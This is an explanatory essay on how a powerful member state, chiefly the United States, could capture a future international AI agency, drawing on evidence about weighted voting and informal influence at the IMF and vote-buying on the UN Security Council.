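# Capture of an international AI agency by its most powerful member state

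## What capture of an international body means and how it is done

An international AI agency would be an organization of governments with power to set rules for advanced AI, verify that countries and companies follow them, or control access to the most capable models. Many people who want one would model it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for signs that a state is diverting material to weapons. A persistent worry about these plans is that the strongest member would use the agency for its own ends. Scholars call this capture, a term from the study of regulators that end up working for the industries they oversee. Because no international AI agency exists yet, the evidence has to come from older bodies such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the UN Security Council and the IAEA itself. The United States is the member most often suspected,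 because it leads in AI and has great influence in most of these bodies. China is second in AI and could do the same in any agency where it was the strongest member.

### The parts of an international organization

States create an intergovernmental organization through a founding treaty, which sets out its purpose, its organs and how it makes decisions. The World Bank, for example, lends to developing countries under a treaty drafted in 1944. Its 189 member states sit on a board of governors, which holds the highest authority but leaves everyday decisions to a smaller board of 25 executive directors. The United States, China, Japan and a few other large shareholders each have their own director. Most members share one, as India does with Bangladesh, Bhutan and Sri Lanka. A permanent staff, the secretariat, works with borrowing governments to find projects, appraises them and recommends some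 to the directors, who decide whether to fund them.

Votes at the Bank are roughly proportional to the capital each member has put in. *The Limits of Expertise in International Organizations* (Malis, Rosendorff and Smith, 2026) gives the American share in March 2026 as 16.97% of the capital and 16.05% of the votes, while Britain and France each have less than 4% of the votes. The directors seldom vote, but the shares still matter because the chair declares a consensus once the speakers on one side hold enough votes to win.

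Most UN agencies instead give each member one vote. They rely on assessed contributions, which members owe by law under an agreed scale, and on voluntary contributions of money, equipment or staff. Every organization also has to be based somewhere (the World Bank is in Washington), and it normally signs a host-country agreement with the host state. The agreement settles who may enter, what premises the organization gets and which immunities its people have.

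### What counts as capture

Capture of an international body is a lasting condition in which the body serves one member's interests when they conflict with its own mandate or rules. The idea comes from domestic regulation. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture as regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the regulated industry, through that industry's own intent and action. People disagree about what the public interest is, so Carpenter, writing in the online magazine ProMarket, suggests using the statute the legislature passed as the standard. For an international body, the standard can be the founding treaty, along with the body's own rules and technical findings.

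A drawback of that standard is that a body that fully follows its treaty counts as uncaptured even if the strongest state wrote the treaty to suit itself. Governments that think the original bargain unfair have a real grievance, but it is about the treaty's terms, so better inspectors or a more independent director-general would not resolve it.

Ordinary influence over an international body does not amount to capture so long as the body's decisions stay within its rules. States lobby, trade favours and use the votes that the treaty gives them, and a large contributor will win more arguments than a small one. Ordinary influence also includes the informal influence that many strong states have, meaning power over decisions beyond what their votes and legal rights give them. Political scientists study this as informal governance.

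Capture also differs from obstruction. A state with a veto can stop an agency from acting, which may do just as much damage, but a captured agency still acts, and it does so in the name of all its members. The remedies differ too, because abolishing the veto would end the obstruction but would not reduce a government's influence over a director-general who owes it the job.

Companies can also capture international bodies. *Towards a legal theory of capture* (Devaux, 2018) examines three international organizations that are especially open to economic actors and involve them in making rules. A company and its home government often want the same thing, which can make it hard to tell whose interest a decision served.

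A test for capture by a state should therefore check whether the body departs from its own rules or findings in that state's favour when the state cares most, and whether other states fail to obtain the same treatment. Routine decisions are weak evidence because a powerful government has no reason to spend effort on decisions it can live with. A body might apply its rules impartially for years before the one case that matters. The comparison with other states distinguishes capture from general laxity, in which an organization bends its rules for everybody.

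Carpenter and Moss would probably find this test too easy to meet. They think observers diagnose capture far too often, usually because somebody benefited from a decision, though almost any decision benefits somebody. They ask for an account of the public interest that is open to challenge, a shift of policy away from it, and deliberate action by the special interest, strong enough to explain a good part of the shift. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, told a railroad president that the new Interstate Commerce Commission "is, or can be made, of great use to the railroads". Scholars have quoted it ever since as proof of capture, but it shows only what one interested man expected.

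Their caution is sound, but requiring proof of intent may be too strict a test for an international secretariat, because staff can favor a powerful member without any instruction for an investigator to find. Malis and colleagues show how this can happen in a mathematical model of a lending body. In the model, the secretariat wants only to get projects approved. The ordinary members care about how much good a project does, and the strongest member, in the simplest version, cares only about its political value. When the staff know little about which projects are good, the other members have little reason to trust their recommendations, so the staff need the strongest member's support to get anything approved. They therefore propose some weak projects that it likes and that they would otherwise have dropped.

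Dropping the requirement of intent raises the risk of a false diagnosis. *The Political Economy of International Organizations*, a review of the literature, finds that the behaviour of these bodies often reflects the interests of politicians, bureaucrats and interest groups. A strange decision may therefore come from officials who were protecting a budget. Not all scholars accept that powerful states dominate, either. Malis and colleagues describe these states' influence, and at times capture, as widely recognized, but they point to a recent challenge by Copelovitch and Powers. Much of the diagnosis depends on the comparison with other states, because bureaucratic habit is a poor explanation if a rival with a similar case got the ordinary treatment.

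Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or with a new agency, and weak when outside influence reduces the benefit of regulation without eliminating it. An AI inspectorate that was lenient with one country's companies could still detect dangerous work in other countries, though those countries might stop admitting its inspectors.

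### The channels

The treaty itself gives a strong state some of its means of control. Weighted voting gives some members more votes than others, usually based on their financial contributions or the size of their economies. A blocking minority, a share of votes large enough to stop a decision but not to pass one, works much like a veto. Legally, both only let a state refuse a decision, but the state can use them to demand concessions in return for its agreement.

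Money is a second means of capture. A member that owes a large part of the dues can delay or withhold payment, and a donor that earmarks its voluntary contributions decides which parts of the body's work will grow.

A powerful member can also gain influence through appointments. Leading members have a large say in who becomes head of an organization and sometimes in whether that person stays. In *Three Ways to Counter Undue Influence in Multilateral Institutions*, Woods (2021) describes a constant tension between the most powerful members and the rest, and in the version published by The Asset she calls the heads "implicitly accountable to the leading powers". A government can also try to place its nationals in important posts below the head, or offer seconded staff, whom it lends to the organization and continues to pay. Smaller members are badly placed to notice because, as Woods observes,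 too many of them send representatives who serve briefly and have little access to information.

An international body without its own laboratories, satellites or specialists must rely on members that have them. For an inspectorate, the most sensitive form of help is third-party information, which is intelligence that one state provides about another. The state providing it chooses what to share, and so has some influence over where inspectors look.

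The host country controls visas and the land the headquarters stands on, and its security services are nearby. A host-country agreement limits these powers on paper.

A strong state can also influence the other members rather than the organization itself. It can offer them aid, loans, trade or military protection in exchange for their votes on the governing board, or threaten to withdraw that support.

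Finally, a state can threaten to leave. The strength of the threat depends on the state's outside option, meaning what it can do without the organization, and on how badly the other members would miss its money and cooperation, so members with the same right to leave can have unequal leverage. According to The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, exit clauses appear in 77% of founding treaties with weighted votes, in 57% of those with majority decisions and one vote per state, and in 41% of those that require unanimity. This pattern makes sense, since a state with a veto has less need to leave.

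These channels affect one another. In the model by Malis and colleagues, a secretariat with more expertise depends less on the strongest member, so that member's large share of the votes gives it less influence. Expertise reduces capture only up to a point, because if the staff become expert enough to win approval on merit alone, the strongest member gets too little from the organization and prefers to leave. The other members have a separate reason to grant that member substantial voting power, since the staff can become reluctant to propose projects if the other members keep too many votes for themselves. The model describes a lender, and an inspectorate could behave differently, because a strong state might want expert inspectors, at least for its rivals' facilities. Still, the designers of an AI agency would face a similar problem, because the state most able to distort the agency's work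 is also the one whose absence would hurt it most.

### Why the question arises for AI

*International AI Institutions*, a literature review from 2023, covered 49 proposals for global AI bodies and sorted them into seven models, from scientific panels to bodies that enforce restrictions. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and judges that nuclear models appear dominant in AI governance, especially in proposals about catastrophic risk and international security. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) outlined an organization modeled on the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. The new organization would write safety standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance.

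The idea still has supporters. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the international chemical weapons agency, call on governments to treat AI as they have treated nuclear weapons and infectious disease. The Russian analyst Vadim Kozyulin, in Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), thinks an AI counterpart of the IAEA is unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control.

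No global body yet has the power to inspect a data centre or a model, although China founded an AI organization in Shanghai in 2026. The only controls on the inputs to AI come from governments, chiefly through American, Japanese and Dutch limits on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

A new agency would start from a very uneven distribution of compute, the hardware and processing power used to train and run AI models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The American share is rising. It was 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese press report on Epoch's data. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, according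 to the same report, but many are less powerful types.

Ownership is even more lopsided. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. Epoch's median estimate of the smuggled total through 2025 is equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly a third of China's compute, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese factories will not soon close the gap, since Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

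The two countries are much closer in models. American companies produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese companies 30, according to The Next Web (2026). Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, before that autumn's American releases. Other countries are far behind. Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, finds that the two countries account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train the leading models in Epoch's database. The United States has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, though the number moving there has fallen 89% since 2017, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

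An AI agency would need chip specialists, testing tools and access to the largest data centres, and it would have to ask the United States or American companies for most of these. Five of those companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so capture by a state and capture by industry could be hard to tell apart. China could offer some of the same help, and its presence might limit how much control Washington could exert over the agency. But with both countries involved, the two governments might also share an interest in keeping inspectors away from their most advanced work.

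Fear of capture can also prevent an agency from being created. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, under which an international organization would have taken over all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance, and warn that an AI scheme that locks in one country's lead will also look unfair to that country's rivals.

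## The IMF: weighted votes and the informal influence of the United States

The International Monetary Fund lends to countries that have run short of foreign currency, usually on condition that they change their economic policies. The United States has always been its largest shareholder. Political scientists have spent more than two decades testing whether American allies get easier loans from the Fund, so it is probably the best-measured case of one state's influence over an international body. The results are more mixed than the Fund's reputation suggests.

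### Quotas, votes and the 85% rule

Each of the Fund's 191 members has a quota, which determines how much money it contributes and roughly follows the size of its economy. Quotas are measured in special drawing rights (SDRs), the Fund's own unit of account. Under the IMF's founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement, a member gets one vote for every SDR 100,000 of quota, plus an equal share of the "basic votes", which make up 5.502% of all votes. Basic votes matter only to very small members. In a 2012 example, the IMF counted 421,961 votes for the United States and 755 for Tuvalu, nearly all of them basic votes in Tuvalu's case. Quotas have grown since then, and the United States now has about 831,000 votes, or 16.5% of the total.

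The IMF (2016) lists the financial decisions that need 85% of the total voting power. Among them are any change in quotas, the sale of the Fund's gold, the expulsion of a member and amendments to the Articles. If every other member agrees, together they still have only 83.5%, so the United States can stop any of these decisions alone. (Votes weighted by compute would do far more for the leader, since a country with over 70% of the total would have a simple majority to itself.)

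The threshold for changing quotas used to be lower. The original Articles, published on the US government's govinfo site, required four-fifths of the votes. A single member therefore needed more than 20% to block a change, which is more than the United States holds today. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) describes how the United States let its share fall over the years to make room for new members and reduce its financial commitment, while protecting its veto. Giving up votes did it little harm as long as its share stayed above 15%.

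A high threshold limits the United States as well. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), a study of the IMF's Board of Governors, cites work by Leech on voting power. The Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power, counts how often a member's votes turn a losing coalition into a winning one. Leech found that American voting power is much greater than the American share of the votes, but that it falls steeply as the required majority rises. At 85%, the United States can block proposals, but so can many combinations of other members, which makes it harder for the United States to pass its own.

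Ordinary loans, by contrast, need only a simple majority of the votes cast, which is the default under the Fund's Articles. The United States is 33.5 percentage points short of a majority. Even the whole G7, the group of rich democracies that includes the United States, has only about 41% of the votes, according to *The Global Democratic Deficit* (Druschke and Nievas, 2026). As at the World Bank, the directors rarely vote formally, but voting shares still determine what counts as a consensus.

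International lenders have approved many loans that the United States opposed. Malis and colleagues cite a State Department count from April 1978, which covered more than 500 loans over about fifteen months. The United States voted against 10 and abstained on 17, and all 27 went through. Between 1992 and 1996 it cast more than 100 votes against development-bank loans on environmental grounds, and nearly always lost. These loans may not have mattered much to the United States. Still, they show that the formal veto cannot explain American control of lending, if such control exists.

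### Who gets the top posts

Under the Articles, the Executive Board's 25 directors, who run the Fund's daily business, choose the managing director. The Articles set no rule about nationality, but by convention the post has always gone to a European. By custom, the first deputy managing director has been an American, as has the president of the World Bank. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Fund created another deputy post in 2011, which a Chinese citizen has held by custom for more than a decade. At the World Bank, a Chinese citizen has been managing director and chief administrative officer since 2024.

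These jobs matter because the directors work largely from papers that management and staff prepare. The managing director also chairs the Board and hires and dismisses the staff. A government with an ally in management can therefore influence a loan before the other members see a proposal.

Under the IMF's treaty, staff owe their duty to the Fund alone, and each member must "refrain from all attempts to influence any of the staff". A government that presses staff over a loan breaks this rule even if the Board later approves the loan by a wide margin. The rule is a firmer standard for judging a charge of capture than the vague idea that the Fund should be impartial.

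The United States has not made filling its seat on the IMF's board a priority. In June 2026 it had no Senate-confirmed representative at either the IMF or the World Bank, and some posts had lacked one for more than a decade. Treasury civil servants fill in, though the Congressional Research Service doubts that they carry the same weight in negotiations. One possible explanation for the vacancies is that the important conversations take place outside the boardroom.

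### Stone's theory of temporary control

The best-known account of those conversations is Randall Stone's *Controlling Institutions* (2011), which draws on the Fund's archives and on interviews with its staff and directors. Stone begins by arguing that a state with attractive alternatives to working through an organization cannot credibly promise to obey rules that go against it when it cares intensely about the result. The other members know that if they always insisted on the formal rules, the strongest state would act without the organization, which would then be much less useful to them too.

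The IMF therefore operates under two sets of rules, one formal and one informal. In ordinary times, members follow the formal rules and share control. When a crisis threatens an urgent American interest, the other members let the United States, in Stone's phrase, "assume temporary control" until the crisis has passed.

The leading state avoids doing this constantly because it would damage the Fund's legitimacy. If Washington overrides the rules too often, borrowers and other members stop trusting the Fund, which makes it less useful to Washington. The other members tolerate the exceptions only while they gain more from membership than they lose from the exceptions. Stone thinks the balance at the IMF has already tipped somewhat, because the Fund leaned so far towards American preferences that it lost much of its legitimacy in the developing world.

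In his account, the Fund's weak Executive Board and strong management make temporary control possible and together preserve a back channel to Washington. Malis and colleagues describe a related argument from a 2008 article by Stone. The staff tell the American directors what terms they would accept from a borrower and deliberately withhold this information from other directors. The secrecy has an innocent reason, since a leak would weaken the staff's position in the negotiation, but it also makes it harder for the other members to tell when Washington has intervened.

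Borrowers can themselves prompt the United States to intervene. A weak state that wants better terms from the IMF often has no option but to appeal to the United States, which asks for political concessions in return.

Under Stone's theory, American influence should appear as exceptions to the Fund's rules, and only when a country that matters to Washington urgently needs money. This is a narrower claim than that allies always get better loans. He tests it on the size of loans, their conditions and how strictly the Fund enforced those conditions, and illustrates it with the crises in Mexico in 1994–95, Indonesia and South Korea in 1997, Russia in 1998 and Argentina in 2001.

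Scholars disagree about how good the American outside option is. The United States issues the world's main reserve currency, and its central bank can lend dollars to other central banks through currency swaps, which few states can match. But Stone concedes that constitutional barriers usually stop the United States from responding to a foreign crisis as quickly or with as much money as the IMF. In *Do We Really Know What We Think We Know*, a paper on the Fund's loans, Copelovitch and Powers (2021) go further and argue that the outside option limits American power within the Fund, because the other large shareholders would often prefer the United States to rescue its friends with its own money and want to know that it has tried.

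Copelovitch and Powers use the example of Mexico in 1995. The Clinton administration proposed a $40 billion rescue, but Congress balked, and the Treasury could provide only $20 billion from a fund it controlled. At the IMF, the Americans lobbied for a large loan, while the Europeans wanted a much smaller one and a bigger American contribution. The Fund approved the larger loan. Stone would see this as the leading state getting its way in an emergency. Copelovitch and Powers think the Board agreed because the United States had shown that it could not finance the rescue alone, which is close to the opposite of a threat to leave. Both readings fit the outcome, but the loan is poor evidence of capture if the Europeans agreed because Mexico's need was greater than they had thought.

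### Influence without an intervention

In Stone's account, US influence depends on US officials intervening. In the model by Malis and colleagues discussed above, staff who want only to get projects approved will favour the strongest member without being told to.

The Fund's voting shares illustrate the mechanism, although the model's main example is the World Bank. A proposal needs 50% of the votes, and the United States holds 16.5%. If the United States supports a proposal, the staff need another 33.5 points from the other members, or about 40% of their combined 83.5. If the United States opposes it, the staff need 50 points from the others, or about 60%. American support therefore reduces the votes needed from other members by a third, although the United States cannot pass or block a proposal alone.

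Before recommending a project, the staff in the model weigh the cost of preparing the proposal (c), the damage to their reputation if it fails (ρ), and the benefit to them if it passes (ψ). They go ahead when the chance of approval is at least (c + ρ) / (ψ + ρ). With a cost of 1, a reputational loss of 1 and a benefit of 3, they need at least an even chance. A project with American backing reaches that chance on weaker evidence that it will do any good, so the staff apply a lower standard to it. Malis and colleagues call this "shading" the recommendations. The bias lies in which projects the staff put forward, since in the model they honestly share everything they know about a project once they recommend it.

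As a result, projects funded with American support are worse on average than those funded against American opposition. Researchers could easily misread this pattern as evidence that Washington had forced bad projects on unwilling staff, or preferred bad projects, when the difference came from selection alone.

The model also addresses Stone's question of why countries such as Germany pay into a body that favours another member. Malis and colleagues argue that these countries do so because they get to spend American money as well as their own, and because they get expert advice on which projects work. Their model leaves out vote trading, which they accept is common, and it treats each project as a single decision, so a government cannot concede on one loan in return for help with the next. Stone's own mathematical model gives the leading state a veto after the organization has decided, which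 fits decisions that need an 85% majority better than it fits loans.

### What the lending record shows

Researchers usually test statistically whether countries close to the United States get more from the Fund than other countries in similar economic trouble. Thacker (1999) was among the first to measure closeness by how often a government voted with the United States in the UN General Assembly. This measure is useful because General Assembly votes are not binding, so governments can vote as they really think. Dreher and Jensen (2007) and Stone (2008) concluded that countries important to Washington got loans with fewer and less strict conditions. Related studies cover loans to elected members of the UN Security Council.

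In 2010, Copelovitch questioned whose influence these studies had measured. He treated the five largest shareholders of the time (the United States, Japan, Germany, France and Britain) as jointly controlling the Fund. Between 1983 and 2003, the correlations between these five countries' voting affinities with borrowers ranged from 0.75 to 0.94, where 1 would mean a perfect match. A borrower close to the United States was usually close to Japan and Germany too, so a study that measured only closeness to the United States could easily credit it with influence the five exercised together. The United States did not always prevail when the five disagreed. In 1989, it supported Mexico's request for a 40% increase in a loan, but British and German opposition delayed the increase.

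Copelovitch and Powers then re-examined the accepted findings with three other measures of closeness: the similarity of two countries' treaty commitments, of their memberships in international organizations, and of their memberships in "intrusive" organizations, which can enforce decisions on their members. They argue that countries give something up when they sign treaties and join organizations, so these choices reveal more than UN votes do. Their largest sample covers 159 countries from 1974 to 2014, or 5,738 country-years, while the samples for loan size and conditions contain between 565 and 741 observations. They compare each country with itself over time and control for population, economic output, type of government, past borrowing and how much money the Fund had available.

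The table shows the change associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in distance, which is a typical difference in the data. The "big five" rows use the average position of the five large shareholders. The count of conditions gives more weight to stricter ones.

| Measure of distance | Distance from | Chance of a new loan programme | Size of loan | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN votes | United States | 3.4 points lower (weak evidence) | no clear change | 9.8 more |
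| UN votes | Big five | 4.5 points lower | no clear change | no clear change |
| Treaties | United States | 5.7 points higher | about 60% larger | 10.4 more |
| Treaties | Big five | no clear change | no clear change | 11.8 more |
| All memberships | United States | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |
| All memberships | Big five | no clear change | about 35% smaller (weak evidence) | no clear change |
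| Intrusive memberships | United States | no clear change | no clear change | 25.8 more |
| Intrusive memberships | Big five | no clear change | no clear change | 25.6 more |

If the Fund simply favoured friends of the United States, countries further from the United States would be less likely to get loans, and would get smaller loans with more conditions. The evidence gives little support to the first two predictions, and on the treaty measure countries further from the United States actually get more and larger loans. The prediction about conditions has much more support, since distance from the United States goes with stricter terms on three of the four measures. But on two of those three, distance from the big five predicts stricter terms about as well, so the pattern could equally reflect a preference shared by the rich shareholders.

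The reversed result for treaties may not mean much. Treaty similarity largely follows trade, and close economic partners of the United States can often get help elsewhere. Brazil, Mexico and Singapore, for example, had access to American currency swaps during the financial crisis of 2008–10. A country with a swap line may never need to apply to the Fund, and one that does apply may be in less trouble and need fewer conditions. American power would then affect the data without anyone putting pressure on the Fund's staff.

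A third factor may confound the results by affecting both a country's closeness to Washington and its treatment by the Fund. UN votes are also an imperfect measure of closeness, because some governments vote with the United States for fear of losing American aid. A vote may also reflect agreement on a resolution and show little about whether the country matters to Washington. Finally, the sample contains only governments that chose to apply for a loan.

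The re-examination does not settle the case against Stone either. If Washington intervenes only in rare emergencies, its influence could easily fail to show up in an average over thousands of country-years. Copelovitch and Powers also checked whether closeness to the United States helps a borrower when Washington differs from the other four, and mostly found no effect. In one test they found hints that the United States could shrink loans to countries it was distant from, though the result depended on the measure used.

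None of these tests is based on direct observation of anyone applying pressure. Forster, Honig and Kentikelenis (2025) came closer by analysing directors' statements in 3,111 Board discussions of developing countries between 1995 and 2015. Malis and colleagues report that comments from the five largest shareholders tracked those shareholders' trade and aid interests. This is good evidence that powerful members pursue national interests within the Fund's formal procedures. However, it is not specific to the United States, and directors break no rule by arguing for their countries' interests at Board meetings.

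### Argentina in 2025

Argentina shows how hard it is to judge a single loan. In April 2025 the Fund approved a four-year, $20 billion programme for the government of Javier Milei, an ally of President Trump. The Fund presented the programme as support for the government's tight budget and move to a more flexible exchange rate.

The suspicion of favouritism grew that autumn, over a series of events that Druschke and Nievas describe. Milei's party lost a local election in Buenos Aires on September 7, and markets fell ahead of the midterm elections in October. On September 22 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, publicly called Argentina an important strategic partner. Trump added his support the next day, and the World Bank announced the same day that it would speed up its help to Argentina. Early in October the Fund's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, also publicly expressed support,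 and Argentine bonds rose. The US Treasury then provided a $20 billion currency swap.

The timing is suggestive, but Druschke and Nievas call it anecdotal. Both institutions already had money at stake in Argentina and a clear reason to calm its creditors before an election. The Fund had also approved the main programme five months earlier, although the Trump administration was in office then too and could have lobbied for it. The case is especially hard to judge because Milei was doing what the Fund usually asks of borrowers as well as what Washington wanted. To show capture, someone would have to find a rule that the Fund relaxed for Argentina but refused to relax for a borrower in similar trouble that lacked Washington's support.

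### Where weighted votes send the money

Druschke and Nievas, whose database covers more than 60 international organizations going back to 1920, find that 1% of the votes at the IMF costs the poorest fifth of countries about 26 times as much, as a share of national income, as it costs the richest fifth. High-income countries hold around 70% of the votes.

Funding follows a similar pattern. About 67% of IMF lending goes to countries aligned with the G7, which Druschke and Nievas identify mainly by the number of cooperation agreements they have signed with its members. Those countries have only 6% of the developing world's population and 3% of its output. At the World Bank's main lending arm, aligned countries receive about 70% of the money and have 52% of the population and 48% of the output. At the UN, where contributions bring far less formal power, only about 20% of the funds go to countries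 aligned with the permanent members of the Security Council, which is much closer to those countries' share of population and output.

The IMF figure is less damning than it looks. The Fund lends to countries in financial trouble, and China and India, which account for a large share of the developing world's population, have rarely borrowed from it. In the data that Copelovitch and Powers use, which run to 2017, China's last programme began in 1986 and India's in 1991. The UN spends much of its money on different things. But Druschke and Nievas also test the link in several other ways, including by following countries after a change of government, and it holds up. They still advise readers to treat it as a systematic pattern, not proof of cause. Their measure also concerns the G7 as a group, so even a causal link would support Copelovitch's picture of shared control at least as well as Stone's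 picture of American control.

### The stalled reform of voting shares

The IMF and the World Bank have been very slow to reallocate votes among their members. China's share of the world economy rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024. After the financial crisis of 2008–09, modest reforms made China the third-largest shareholder in both institutions, behind the United States and Japan. China still has the widest gap of any member between its share of the world economy and its share of the votes, a grievance that helped prompt it to found the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. The United States still holds just over the 15% of World Bank votes needed to block changes to the Bank's founding treaty.

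The existing shareholders have found ways to take new money without giving up votes. Stone notes that when governments tripled the IMF's resources in 2009, they expanded its credit lines from large members and left quotas unchanged. China has committed about $63 billion to the Fund in supplementary money that carries no votes, in addition to about $40 billion that does. Its share of contributions to the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries rose from 0.10% in the round negotiated in 2007 to 3.84% in the 2021 round, with little or no effect on its formal power.

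The Congressional Research Service gives arguments for and against a larger voting share for China. A fairer share could make borrowers more willing to trust the IMF and the World Bank, and would probably bring in more money. On the other side, it lists reports that Chinese officials pressed the Bank's Taiwanese employees to obtain Chinese passports, blocked a Bank report that recommended reform of China's state-owned companies, and pushed Bank officials to improve China's rating in a prominent publication. If the last of these reports is accurate, Chinese officials tried to change the Bank's own findings in China's favour, which threatens an institution's independence more directly than most of the American influence on IMF loans that scholars have documented. China did not need a veto to attempt this, so keeping its voting share low may offer less protection than American legislators hope.

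## The UN Security Council: vetoes and favours for elected members

The IMF's loans are hard to judge because countries close to Washington differ from other countries in many other ways. The UN Security Council provides a better test. Most of its members serve for two years and then have to leave, so researchers can compare how the United States, the IMF and the World Bank treated the same country before, during and after its term. The Council also matters to any inspectorate, because it is where the IAEA's governing board reports states that break nuclear inspection rules, as the board did with Iran in 2026.

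### How the Council votes

The Council has 15 members. Five are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UN General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms and replaces half of them each year. Elected members cannot serve two terms in a row. In 2026 the elected members are Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Denmark, Greece, Latvia, Liberia, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia, according to RTTNews' *Kyrgyzstan elected as non-permanent member of Security Council for first time*.

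A resolution on a matter of substance needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member. By long practice, a permanent member can abstain without blocking it. *Bilateral or Multilateral?* (Dreher, Lang and colleagues, 2021) covers every vote from 1946 to 2015. Of the 2,530 proposals put to a vote, 2,259 passed, permanent members vetoed 230, and only 41 failed for lack of votes.

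The elected members have almost no formal voting power. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) cites a calculation based on the Shapley-Shubik index, another standard measure of voting power. The index covers every order in which the 15 members could join a coalition and measures how often each member's arrival turns it into a winning one. An elected member has this effect only if it joins ninth, after all five permanent members and three other elected ones, which happens in about 0.19% of the possible orders. The figure for each permanent member is 19.6%.

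The elected members' votes matter even though they have no veto. When all five permanent members agree, they still need four more votes, so any seven elected members can block a resolution. A government that wants to go to war also gains from a wide majority. Dreher, Lang and colleagues cite research showing that a unanimous resolution raises American public support for the use of force by 6 to 10 percentage points.

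### What the veto does to inspections

An inspectorate can report a violation but usually has little power to punish it. Only the Security Council can order every UN member to impose sanctions. A permanent member can veto such an order, so it has no reason to fear UN sanctions if inspectors find against it, and it can protect its allies in the same way.

In 2017 a joint investigation by the UN and the international chemical weapons agency concluded that Syria, a Russian ally, had used sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate, which ended the investigation. In 2024 another Russian veto ended the work of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. The United States has often used its veto to protect Israel. In December 2017 all 14 other members supported a draft resolution criticising US recognition of Jerusalem as Israel's capital,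 and the United States vetoed it.

These vetoes are obstruction rather than capture, because a veto can block action but cannot get another country condemned. For that, even the strongest member needs eight more votes and no veto from the other four permanent members. If an AI agency relied on the Council for enforcement, the United States and China could each block sanctions against themselves, even though they have most of the world's AI compute. Either could press for action against other countries, but it would need votes from elected members and might pay for them.

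### What a seat is worth in aid

Kuziemko and Werker tested whether the United States pays elected members for their votes. They used data on American aid to developing countries from 1946 to 2001 and UN development aid to them from 1960 to 2001. A rise in aid during a country's term could have three explanations. The country might be selling its vote, its seat might draw attention to its needs, or its growing importance in the world might bring it both a seat and more aid.

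A simple comparison of members with non-members could not separate these explanations, because regional powers such as Brazil win seats more often than countries such as Laos or Paraguay. Kuziemko and Werker therefore compared each country with itself over time, allowing for regional trends and for changes that affected all countries in a given year. They estimated that a seat increased American aid by 59% and UN aid by 8% on average. The evidence for both figures is weak, since the American one is statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level and the UN one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

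The results are clearer for the years when the Council mattered most. Kuziemko and Werker sorted the years into three roughly equal groups by the number of *New York Times* articles that mentioned the Council. In the quietest years, members got essentially no extra American aid. In the busiest years, American aid to members rose by nearly 170% and UN aid by 53%. This is a natural experiment, in which chance rather than the researcher decides who gets the treatment. Countries start campaigning for seats years ahead, so they cannot arrange to be on the Council during a crisis. Cameroon and Angola, for example, could not have known that they would be members when the Bush administration sought support for invading Iraq.

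Timing provides a further check. The table converts Kuziemko and Werker's estimates into percentages, measured against the country's usual level of aid.

| Year | US aid | UN aid |
|---|---|---|
| Year before election | 4% lower | no change |
| Year of election | 52% higher | 7% higher |
| First year on the Council | 55% higher | 10% higher |
| Second year on the Council | 104% higher | 19% higher |
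| First year after leaving | 22% higher | 13% higher |
| Second year after leaving | 16% higher | 4% higher |

Only three of these figures are statistically significant even at the 10% level: the American increases in the election year and the second year of service, and the UN increase in the second year. But when Kuziemko and Werker grouped the election year with the two years of service, American aid was clearly higher than in the surrounding years. Aid also fell back once the country had left the council. It should have stayed high if a seat had made donors more aware of a country's poverty, or if the country had become permanently more important.

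The size of the effect depends heavily on how years without aid are treated. Kuziemko and Werker used the logarithm of aid, which is undefined at zero, so they entered $1 for those years. This makes a change from no aid to a modest amount look like an enormous increase. When they left out the years without aid, the increase in the busiest years fell from about 170% to about 40%. It was still statistically significant, but members in the quietest years now seemed to get about 40% less American aid than usual, which vote-buying does not explain. They estimated the average gain for a typical developing country at $16 million from the United States and $1 million from the UN, rising to $45 million and $8 million in important years.

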